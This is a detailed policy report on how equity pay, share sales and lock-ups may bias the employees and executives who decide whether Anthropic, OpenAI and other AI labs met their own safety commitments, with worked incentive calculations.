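# Financial conflicts of interest among staff who judge AI labs' safety compliance

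## Who decides whether an AI lab kept its safety commitments

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they will test their models for, the protections they will put in place, and the people inside the company who decide whether those protections are good enough. The dangers are severe, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, or one that speeds up AI research faster than people can supervise it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early and influential framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes them as a foundation for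 laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The people who decide whether an AI company has kept its safety commitments usually work for that company. Engineers run the tests, one or two executives approve the conclusions, and directors hear the results. Most of these people receive part of their pay in company stock. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release, or that the company broke its own rules, can delay revenue and lower the value of that stock, so the people with the most influence over the finding often stand to lose money from it.

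### What a compliance judgment consists of

Judging whether a company complied usually takes several decisions. Somebody must decide whether a model crossed a capability threshold (a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection), whether its protections were adequate, whether a departure from the written policy amounts to a breach, and whether to tell the board or the public about it. Each decision leaves more room for judgment than an outsider might expect.

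Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automating research. For the acceleration test, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise have expected and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. It must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a doubled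 year would bring about 9 × 9 = 81. To apply the test, the company has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI help, which cannot be observed, and then decide how much of any speed-up to attribute to extra staff or chips instead.

Anthropic has found this hard in practice. When it determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, it conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the definition in April and again in July. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed slightly older models using extensive non-public data from Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic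 risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Competent people with the same data can disagree about whether a threshold like this has been crossed, and a financial interest would have the most room to influence such judgments.

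Judging whether safeguards are adequate has also come to depend more on argument. Early versions of the RSP tied each level of capability to required protections, and GovAI recounts that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not have them ready in time. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that structure for future models because Anthropic considered fixed lists of controls too rigid. Anthropic now asks how strongly a developer can argue that, for example, small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's model. It admits in the same document that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It also presents its most demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot commit to following alone. A safety decision-maker, meaning the employee, officer or director whose finding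 the company treats as the answer, therefore has to judge whether an argument is good enough, and sometimes whether the company was obliged to make it.

Anthropic itself reported the clearest early example of breaches. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it listed several places where it had not met the policy's exact terms. One round of evaluations finished three days late. Some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the staff had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and it responded partly by changing the rules, for instance by extending the testing interval from three months to six. The changes may well have been sensible, since the lapses look small, but the same company ran the tests, found the lapses,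 judged their seriousness and rewrote the rules.

Outsiders sometimes read the text differently. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The RSP required the company to publish a discussion of the risks once it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic broke this rule because its launch partners had the model weeks before the public announcement. The complaint depends on whether giving a model to partners counts as public deployment, and the post notes that Anthropic had not defined public release. Within the company, such questions go to an officer whose duties include interpreting the policy.

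A lab can depart from its stated safeguards without breaching its commitments, even when no one disputes the departure. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic must either keep its safeguards in line with what its last risk report describes or track and report noteworthy deviations. In August 2026, it disclosed that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for eleven months of contractor work, covering about 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). As the clause is worded, reporting such a lapse may count as compliance.

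### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic makes most of these judgments in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, plus any internal model that the company has determined could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on. Internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report, then ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. They usually consult trusted outsiders too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

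The draft and the feedback next go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide on any deployment or development plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they send it, along with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that Anthropic created to help hold the company to its public mission. The decision does not ordinarily require the consent of the board or the LTBT.

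The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The argument is that other companies' models already expose the world to high risk, so one more model adds comparatively little. The RSP does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. Presumably the CEO and the RSO do, since they receive the report first.

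The automated-research threshold described above also affects outside review. Anthropic must complete a full external review whenever a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers "highly capable" models, and a model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed that threshold. A finding that the threshold remains uncrossed therefore also means that the review is not mandatory. However, the LTBT can request an external review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewers. Any one of the CEO, the RSO, the board and the LTBT can judge a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version, which makes a weak argument harder to hide. Until July 2026, the policy promised that version to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access,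 according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but version 3.4 of the policy gives them no part in the final determination.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and oversees the resources for carrying it out. The RSO also proposes amendments to the policy jointly with the CEO, settles questions of interpretation, and receives reports of violations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Both are co-founders. The RSP does not specify who holds the office, and it does not bar the RSO from having another executive job or a founder's stake.

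The bodies above the two decision-makers are more independent of them, but not fully. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before listing its shares, describes the LTBT as a body of "financially disinterested" trustees. The LTBT holds a special class of stock that carries no economic rights but generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders have a separate special share, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Amodei sits on the board that receives his determinations, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. Employees other than the founders get another class of stock, with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets this arrangement as ultimately allowing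 founders and employees, who have a financial stake in the company, to overrule the LTBT if they act together.

Some of the largest safety decisions are made outside this process. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview documentation, Anthropic withheld that model because of a separate judgment about its hacking ability, not because of any RSP requirement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, a decision Amodei announced in an essay. Holding back a product is costly, at least in the short run, so both decisions are evidence against the view that stock ownership alone determines the outcome. But in the Mythos case, at least, the same executives could have released the model without breaching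 their policy, and outsiders have only the executives' judgment to rely on.

### Reports of noncompliance

An employee who thinks the company has broken the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) can report it, by name or anonymously. Anthropic commits that the people who can receive reports will include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company then investigates, records the report and its findings, and takes "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if it finds the report substantiated. Anthropic introduced a revised internal procedure in February 2026 and published it in March. The revision added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The policy also includes protections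 against retaliation and limits non-disparagement clauses (promises not to criticise the company).

Anthropic's board receives a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not they were substantiated. This is a real safeguard, because nobody lower down can hide a complaint from the board by dismissing it. The board gets prompt notice only if a report is found to be substantiated and to involve a material safety risk. Even then, Anthropic "may" notify the public but has not committed to doing so.

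Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify who investigates a report or who decides whether it is substantiated, so an employee with equity may well do both. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This review can establish that the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer received and signed a risk assessment, but it does not cover whether they were right to sign it.

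### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Companies revise their frameworks often (Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the arrangements at other developers are described here as of the dates given. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, staff write reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, reviews these reports and recommends a course of action. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in September 2024, when Sam Altman, the CEO, left it.

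OpenAI's safety staff have less formal power than Anthropic's RSO, because they advise on the decision while the RSO shares in making it. However, OpenAI's framework expressly lets its directors overturn a release decision, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a vote by the board and the LTBT only in the marginal-risk case. Either board can still instruct or dismiss its chief executive. Neither company ordinarily needs approval from anyone outside management before a release.

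Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils approve the response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability. The framework names an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council and a compliance council at Google. Under Meta's framework of the same month, an assessment of remaining risk goes through research and product teams to a leadership team, which can approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI, now SpaceXAI, gave the least detail, writing in August 2025 that it intended to designate "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. All of these people are insiders, and Alphabet, Meta and SpaceXAI are harder to assess than Anthropic because their frameworks list committees or roles and rarely name the people who fill them.

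### Conflicts of interest and pay in equity

The US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) contains a widely used definition of a conflict of interest. It defines one as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. Under this definition, a person's situation is enough to create a conflict, whatever the person then does. The shares a doctor buys in a drug company may influence her without her noticing, or may not influence her at all, but she has a conflict from the day she buys them, even if every prescription she writes afterwards is right.

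An RSO with a founder's stake in an AI company has a conflict of interest because he owns stock and rules on matters that can move its price. The term does not accuse him of misconduct, since it applies whether he is scrupulous or careless. Anthropic uses the concept the same way for outsiders, barring anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports, however honest they are. The RSP contains no matching rule for the two people who make the final determination.

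The financial interest usually takes the form of equity, meaning any stake in a company's value that somebody receives as pay. A share is a slice of ownership. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so an employee with an option at $10 gains $20 if the share reaches $30 and nothing if it stays below $10. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met, typically a period of continued work and, at some private companies, also a sale or stock-market listing. Until its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits rather than shares. Grants usually vest over several years, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments, and somebody who leaves early normally forfeits the unvested part.

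Companies have published more about who holds which power than about what each of those people owns.

| Role | Power over the finding | Known form of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: subject-matter experts | Assess the risks and draft the Risk Report | Salary and equity |
| Anthropic: RSO (Jared Kaplan, appointed October 2024) | Makes the final determination with the CEO; interprets the policy; receives noncompliance reports | Co-founder's equity |
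| Anthropic: CEO (Dario Amodei) | Makes the final determination with the RSO | Co-founder's equity |
| Anthropic: board | Learns of decisions; must approve where marginal risk plays a major role; approves changes to the RSP | Co-founders' equity for Dario and Daniela Amodei; other directors' terms differ |
| Anthropic: LTBT | Learns of decisions; must approve where marginal risk plays a major role; can request external review | Its special stock has no economic rights; the company calls the trustees financially disinterested |
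| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Reviews the evidence and recommends | Salary and equity (PPUs before the 2025 restructuring) |
| OpenAI: CEO or delegate | Makes the final decision | Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he held no equity; other executives hold it |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Oversees the process; the full board can reverse a decision | Before the restructuring, OpenAI stated that its independent directors held no equity |
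| Google DeepMind: internal councils | Review and approve response plans | Salary and Alphabet stock |
| Meta: leadership team | Approves release or asks for more work | Salary and Meta stock |
| SpaceXAI: risk owners | Take responsibility for assigned risks | Salary and company equity |

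## How stock and options tie personal wealth to a safety finding

Somebody who owns stock in an AI company and has to judge its safety can estimate what an adverse finding would cost them personally. A finding counts as adverse here if it concludes that a model crossed a threshold, that its safeguards fall short, or that the company broke its own policy. The estimate is a product of three numbers:

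Expected personal cost = value of holdings × expected fall in the share price × change in probability

The expected fall is the fraction of its value the stock would lose if the company delayed a release or disclosed a breach. The change in probability is how much the finding changes the chance of that delay or disclosure. If a release has a 20% chance of being delayed anyway, and an adverse finding would raise that to 70%, the change is 50 percentage points, or 0.5.

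Dario Amodei, who makes Anthropic's final determination together with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), owned about 240 million shares when the company listed in November 2026. At the offering price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026), they were worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall would cost him about $2 billion. His decision largely settles whether a release goes ahead, so the probability that it changes the outcome can be close to 1, which keeps the expected cost near the full $2 billion.

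An evaluator at the same company might have $3 million in stock and a salary of $400,000. A 10% fall in the share price would cost her $300,000, or nine months' pay before tax. But she writes one part of a report that other people can overrule. If her finding raises the chance of a delay by ten percentage points, her expected loss is $30,000, less than a month's pay. The people with the most power over a finding therefore tend to have more at stake, both because they usually own more stock and because their opinion is more likely to affect its price.

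The 10% is an illustration, since nobody can know in advance how investors will react to a delay. A decision-maker's bias depends on the drop they expect, whether or not they are right. A 10% drop would not be extreme for this stock. Novaknown calculates in *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) that the price fell 27% between the first public trade, at $111.50, and the close on 24 November, which took about $7 billion off each founder's paper wealth in less than a week. Swings of that size might make a loss from a safety decision harder to notice afterwards, but they do not make the expected loss smaller.

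Dollar sums also exaggerate the difference in temptation between a founder and an employee. Economists often assume that people judge a gain or loss as a share of what they already have. On that assumption, a 10% loss hurts equally whether it reduces $20 billion to $18 billion or $3 million to $2.7 million, provided the stock is all that the person owns. One could argue that it hurts the employee more, since $300,000 may be the deposit on a house, while a billionaire's spending will not change. But a founder may still care about the loss, because people who run companies may want wealth for influence or to give away. All seven Anthropic founders have pledged most of theirs to charity.

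Both cases are unusual because so much of the person's money is in one company. Suppose an ordinary investor has $3 million in a fund that tracks the whole market, and Anthropic makes up 2% of it. She owns $60,000 of Anthropic stock and loses $6,000 if it falls by 10%, one-fiftieth of the evaluator's loss. She may even recover some of that if Anthropic's customers move to a rival that the fund also owns. The evaluator has no such offsetting investment, and her salary comes from the same company, so whatever lowers the stock price may also threaten her next raise or her job.

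### Options and unvested grants

Stock options gain and lose value more sharply than shares. An option's intrinsic value is what the holder would gain by using it at once, which is the share price minus the fixed purchase price, called the strike. With the share at $83, an option with a $50 strike has an intrinsic value of $33. If the share falls by 10%, to $74.70, the option loses the same $8.30, which is about 25% of its intrinsic value. An evaluator whose $3 million consisted entirely of such options would lose about $755,000, nearly two years' salary.

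The effect depends on how close the strike is to the current price.

| Holding | Intrinsic value at $83 | After a 10% fall in the share | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | $83.00 | $74.70 | 10% |
| Option with a $2.91 strike | $80.09 | $71.79 | 10.4% |
| Option with a $50 strike | $33.00 | $24.70 | 25% |
| Option with a $75 strike | $8.00 | $0 | 100% |

These percentages somewhat overstate the loss on an option with years left to run, because the share price may recover, which makes the option worth more than its intrinsic value.

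The second row fits most Anthropic options better than the third. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average strike of $2.91, along with more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. Options with a strike that low rise and fall in value almost exactly as shares do. Strikes presumably vary a good deal, since companies normally set them near the stock's estimated value on the day of the grant. Investors in Anthropic's spring 2026 funding round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, so a strike around $50 is plausible for options granted then. If so, the most sensitive options belong to recent recipients, including new employees who have had little time to build other savings.

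Unvested equity also ties an employee's wealth to keeping her job. A fall in the share price takes away a fraction of a holding, but an employee who leaves normally forfeits everything that has not yet vested. The formula therefore needs a second term, the value of unvested equity multiplied by the increase in the chance of losing the job. If half of the evaluator's $3 million is unvested and an adverse finding makes her departure five percentage points more likely, the extra expected cost is $75,000, more than twice the $30,000 she stood to lose through the share price. Somebody who advises without deciding may have more to fear financially from her boss's reaction than from the market's. Anthropic's rules against retaliation help with this, but they cannot do much for an employee who would feel obliged to resign, and so give up $1.5 million, if her superiors ignored her.

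The founders are in nearly the opposite position. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each received about 2.4 million restricted stock units (RSUs) in February 2026 and another 537,000 in July, which vest quarterly over several years as long as they stay. At $83 a share, each sibling's units are worth about $244 million, little more than 1% of what each already owns. Losing the job would therefore reduce their wealth very little unless it also lowered the share price.

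### What the companies have disclosed about pay

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gives the most detailed picture of what safety decision-makers at any of the private labs owned. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets out its ownership table. Each co-founder held between 232 million and 244 million shares, about 1.4% of the company. Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), held 242 million, slightly more than Dario Amodei. Kaplan and Amodei, who sign off Anthropic's risk assessments, together held stock worth about $40 billion at the offering price. Sam McCandlish, the previous RSO, held 232 million shares. These counts include options and RSUs due to vest within 60 days, but those are a tiny part of the total.

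Annual pay matters much less to top Anthropic executives than the shares they hold. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* that Amodei received $18 million in 2025 and his sister received $16.4 million, mostly in stock and options. Their salaries rose to $1.4 million each in July 2026. A 10% fall in the share price would cost Dario Amodei about 1,400 times that salary. Krishna Rao, an executive who is not a founder, had a salary of $720,250 and received options on 1.4 million shares after joining in 2024.

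Anthropic pays all its co-founders equally, according to the prospectus. It publishes detailed pay figures only for the Amodeis, but Gerut infers from the identical option and RSU counts that the other five received the same awards. Equal pay removes one possible source of bias, because the company could not easily give Kaplan a bigger bonus for a convenient ruling without giving the other six co-founders the same bonus. His financial interest in the ruling comes almost entirely from the company's overall value.

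Figures for ordinary staff are estimates. *Anthropic's IPO* (Fore, 2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion at the offering price, or about $44 million each, but a few hundred very large holdings pull up that average. At least 400 early hires hold more than $100 million. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, which would put the typical stake at around $10 million. The invented evaluator's $3 million in stock is therefore modest. Her salary is realistic for a technical post, as Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering base salaries above $400,000. If she held $10 million in stock, a 10% fall in its value would cost her two and a half years' pay.

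The best-known figure for OpenAI is its average stock-based pay in 2025, which was $1.5 million per employee across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), which relies on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The company's stock pay equaled 46.2% of its revenue. The $1.5 million is one year's pay, whereas the Anthropic estimates cover everything staff have accumulated, including years of growth in the share price. An OpenAI employee who received the average amount for several years could own far more than $1.5 million.

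By contrast, Sam Altman, who makes or delegates OpenAI's final decision on a release, still owned no equity in February 2026, so the formula gives him an expected cost of zero. His 2024 salary was $76,001. In October he told *Vanity Fair* that if putting the mission first made OpenAI's share price fall, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). A fall would cost Altman nothing directly, but it could cost the staff who prepare the evidence for him a lot of money. The formula also leaves out other reasons he may have to want a release, such as his standing as chief executive or the expectations of investors whose money he raised.

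The companies routinely offer equity to safety staff. In late 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to run the technical side of its safety framework, at a salary of $555,000 plus equity. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) also reports the $555,000 figure. According to OpenAI's advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, the person hired would guide the interpretation of test results and make sure that they "directly inform launch decisions". OpenAI also reserved the right to change pay in response to company results. The clause looks like standard employment wording, but it makes even the salary depend to some degree on how well the business does.

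Less senior posts also come with a salary plus equity. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* offers $325,000 plus equity for forecasting severe risks and helping judge how much danger remains after safeguards. Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* offered between $190,000 and $285,000 plus equity for a job on the team that checks whether the company's activities comply with the policy. Another version of that advertisement lists, among the duties, gathering the reviews required before each launch to confirm that the model meets the relevant standard. These are close to compliance jobs, and the people who hold them gain when the launch succeeds.

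None of this suggests that the companies grant stock to influence safety findings. Anthropic's general recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists equity as a staff benefit alongside parental leave and retirement plans. A lab that paid its evaluators only in cash would need another way to compete for them. The advertisements do not state the size of the equity grants, so an outsider cannot work out how financially exposed any particular safety team is.

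### When equity rewards caution

Keeping quiet about a safety problem can also cost employees money, because a dangerous model may do enough damage to make the company's stock collapse. Defenders of employee ownership can fairly say that this risk gives an employee with most of her savings in the company a motive to look hard for problems.

Whether the motive is strong enough depends on the numbers. Suppose that an adverse finding would delay a release and remove the hazard, that the delay would lower the share price by 10%, and that a disaster would lower it by 60%. If the chance of disaster without the delay is *h*, then:

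Expected cost of delay = value of holdings × 10%

Expected cost of silence = value of holdings × *h* × 60%

Caution is more profitable when the second line is larger, which happens when *h* exceeds 10/60, or about 17%. The value of the holdings appears in both lines and cancels out, so owning more stock raises the amount at stake but does not change which answer is more profitable.

At a 30% chance of disaster, silence costs the evaluator with $3 million an expected $540,000 and a delay costs her only $300,000, so her financial interest matches her duty. If the chance is 5%, silence costs an expected $90,000 and a delay still costs $300,000, so she would be $210,000 better off, on average, if the model were released. Few people outside the company would accept a one-in-twenty chance of, for example, a mass-casualty attack. Equity is therefore a poor guide when the risk is higher than the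 public would tolerate but below the 17% at which caution starts to pay. The evaluator also has a conscience, a reputation and possibly her own life to protect, and these may easily outweigh the money.

The threshold depends heavily on how investors react to a delay. If they marked the stock down by only 1%, a delay would be in stockholders' financial interest whenever the chance of disaster exceeded 1.7%. If they took the delay as a sign of good management and the price did not fall, stockholders would have no financial reason to oppose it. A company that sells its products partly on their safety might hope for that reaction, but only price movements after real decisions can show whether investors react that way.

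Equity gives staff the most reason to want a fault found before launch when the harm it would cause is likely, would happen soon and could be clearly traced to the company. For example, if an AI agent deletes customers' files in its first week on the market, the customers know whose product did it and can cancel their contracts, and the staff still own their shares when the failure becomes public.

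Misuse is harder to trace to one company. Someone who builds a biological weapon with AI's help might have used several companies' models, or one that anybody can download, and investigators might never establish which model helped. Under the same assumptions as before, if a disaster has only a one-in-four chance of being traced to the company, the chance of disaster has to reach about 67% before a stockholder gains financially from caution. The financial incentive for caution is weakened in the same way when a model slightly increases a danger to which other companies' models already contribute.

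Much of the harm would also fall on people who own no stock and have no contract with the company. Shareholders lose money only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers make the company pay, and they can never lose more than their shares are worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, so a catastrophe that did $15 trillion of damage could cost its shareholders at most a tenth of that amount.

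Options weaken the case for caution further, because an option's value cannot fall below zero. The holder of an option with a $50 strike loses about 25% of its intrinsic value in the 10% fall and all of it in the 60% fall, so caution pays only if the chance of disaster exceeds 25%, compared with 17% for shares. With a $75 strike, the 10% fall already wipes out the intrinsic value, so the 60% fall causes no additional loss. A person who owned only those options and considered only their intrinsic value would never gain financially from the delay.

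The incentives change somewhat once a breach has happened, because disclosure can no longer prevent it and someone else may reveal it. Suppose that admitting a breach would lower the share price by 10%, while an exposed cover-up would lower it by 25%. If the chance of exposure is 30%, the expected loss from concealment is 7.5%, so staff who hold stock lose less by hiding the breach. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 12.5%, and they lose less by admitting it. Measures that make leaks more likely can therefore give these staff a financial reason to disclose. Anthropic's rule that at least 200 employees must see the unredacted Risk Report probably has some of this effect.

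Finally, stock gives its holder a financial reason to prevent a disaster only if the harm would arrive while she still owns it. An employee who expects to sell half of her shares before any disaster could happen risks only the other half by staying silent, but a delay today would lower the price of all of them, so her threshold for speaking up doubles from 17% to 33%. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, Novaknown reports, and no later discovery about a model's safety will lower the price they received. But that was only about 1.4% of what each of them owned. They kept about 237 million shares apiece, so a disaster two or three years from now could still destroy most of their wealth if they hold on to them. In this respect, their interests are closer to the public's than those of an employee who sells at the first opportunity.

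## Tender offers, lock-ups and the timing of safety decisions

Employees of a private company cannot easily sell their shares, because no exchange lists the stock and the company can usually block a private sale. Someone with $3 million on paper may still be unable to buy a house. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore arranged tender offers, in which staff can sell some of their equity to investors at a set price during a short window. Because these sales happen about once a year, the date of a safety finding can affect an employee's finances almost as much as its content.

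### How a tender offer works

In a tender offer, the company and the buyer usually agree on a price, often the one from the latest funding round. OpenAI's December 2024 tender offer with the Japanese investor SoftBank followed this practice. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that SoftBank offered $210 a share, in line with the $157 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in October. SoftBank agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock.

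Only people who had received their OpenAI equity more than two years earlier could sell. About 400 current and former employees qualified, at a time when the company employed more than 2,000 people. Each could sell up to $10 million of vested stock and had until 24 December to decide. Together they could offer $2 billion of stock, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion. If they offered more than that, OpenAI would still let current employees sell their full $10 million, but might limit former employees to a lower amount, with a minimum of $2 million.

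Staff can't be sure of getting the money until the sale closes. Buyers can normally withdraw if something seriously damages the business before then, and the company can decide not to hold a sale at all. OpenAI told staff in 2024 that it would try to arrange a sale roughly every year, depending on how the company and the market were doing, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

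### The weeks before a sale

Suppose the evaluator with $3 million in stock and a $400,000 salary can sell a fifth of her holding, worth $600,000, in a tender offer that closes in six weeks. She has just found that the company's newest model crosses a dangerous threshold, and her superiors will accept the finding whenever she submits it.

If she submits it today, the stock loses 10% of its value, and the buyers are equally likely to go ahead at the lower price or withdraw. If they go ahead, she receives $540,000 and has lost $60,000. If they withdraw, she still has shares worth $540,000 on paper but may have to wait a year for another chance to sell. Shares she cannot sell are worth less to her than cash, since the price may fall further and she may need the money sooner. If she would accept 25% less to have cash now, the unsold shares are worth $405,000 to her, and she has lost $195,000.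 Her average loss is $127,500.

If she submits the finding the day after the sale closes, she avoids that loss. Her other $2.4 million of stock falls by 10% either way. Waiting six weeks is therefore worth $127,500 to her, nearly four months' salary, even if the finding itself doesn't change.

She could get the money without hiding anything, by repeating a test or asking for a second opinion. Both are often good practice, and she might not know herself how much the sale had influenced her. A reviewer can check a doubtful conclusion against the data, but it is much harder to show that a careful test should have finished three weeks earlier. If the company released the model while she waited, the public would bear the risk.

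An evaluator's colleagues also have money at stake. Several hundred of them may be planning to sell in the same tender offer, and some will have arranged a mortgage or a tax payment around it. If she reports a problem a week before the closing date, she may upset their plans, and she has to keep working with them.

### The sale pending when OpenAI dismissed its chief executive

In the autumn of 2023, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, three times the company's April valuation. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. A day later, *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale was in its final stages but its future was now uncertain. After Altman won his job back late on 21 November, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue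 After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was on again. CNBC (2023) reported that staff would have until 5 January to take part. OpenAI completed the deal early in 2024.

While Altman was out, employees signed an open letter demanding his return and threatened to leave in large numbers. Anyone with equity to sell stood to gain from his reinstatement, and the timing is consistent with employees signing for the money, but they had other reasons to sign. The board had said only that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it, which many staff may have thought too vague to justify such upheaval. Microsoft's chief executive had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would run a new AI lab there, so employees could reasonably fear that their company was about to collapse. Some were presumably loyal to Altman, and others may have signed because everyone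 around them had.

Even staff with a purely financial motive may not have been acting to protect the tender offer, because OpenAI's collapse would have taken away most of their equity's value whether or not a sale was pending. Comparing the signing rates of staff who could sell and staff who could not could help isolate the sale's effect. If the 2023 sale had a two-year rule like the one in 2024, many recent hires had nothing to sell yet. Their signatures would be evidence against the simplest explanation, that staff signed to protect the sale, although these hires would still have had unvested equity to protect.

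The board did not present the dismissal as a finding under a safety policy, so the case is only a rough guide to how staff would react to one. But it shows that a board decision can endanger a share sale within a day. OpenAI said its independent directors held no equity, so they had no personal stake in the tender offer. The employees whose cooperation they needed did have a stake, and within two weeks Altman was back and much of the board had changed. Whatever the employees' motives, directors with no stock may find it hard to enforce a decision that costs their staff a large payout.

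### Who may sell

By June 2024, OpenAI had held three tender offers: one in mid-2021, one between April and June 2023, and the Thrive sale, whose later round for former staff ran until March 2024. CNBC obtained an internal document showing that former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two of the sales, former employees could sell only $2 million each, while current staff could sell $10 million. Former employees who had joined a competitor could not take part in the tender and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved.

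OpenAI said it separated out people at competitors because the law required it to share certain information with every seller in the same tender, and in the past that had included unannounced details of its dealings with Microsoft. This is a fair concern, but the rules also made it expensive to leave on principle. An employee with $10 million in vested equity who resigned over a safety decision could sell $8 million less in the next round than if she had stayed, and she would have to wait longer to sell the rest. If she took a job at another AI developer, a likely employer for someone with her skills, she would lose her place in the official tender.

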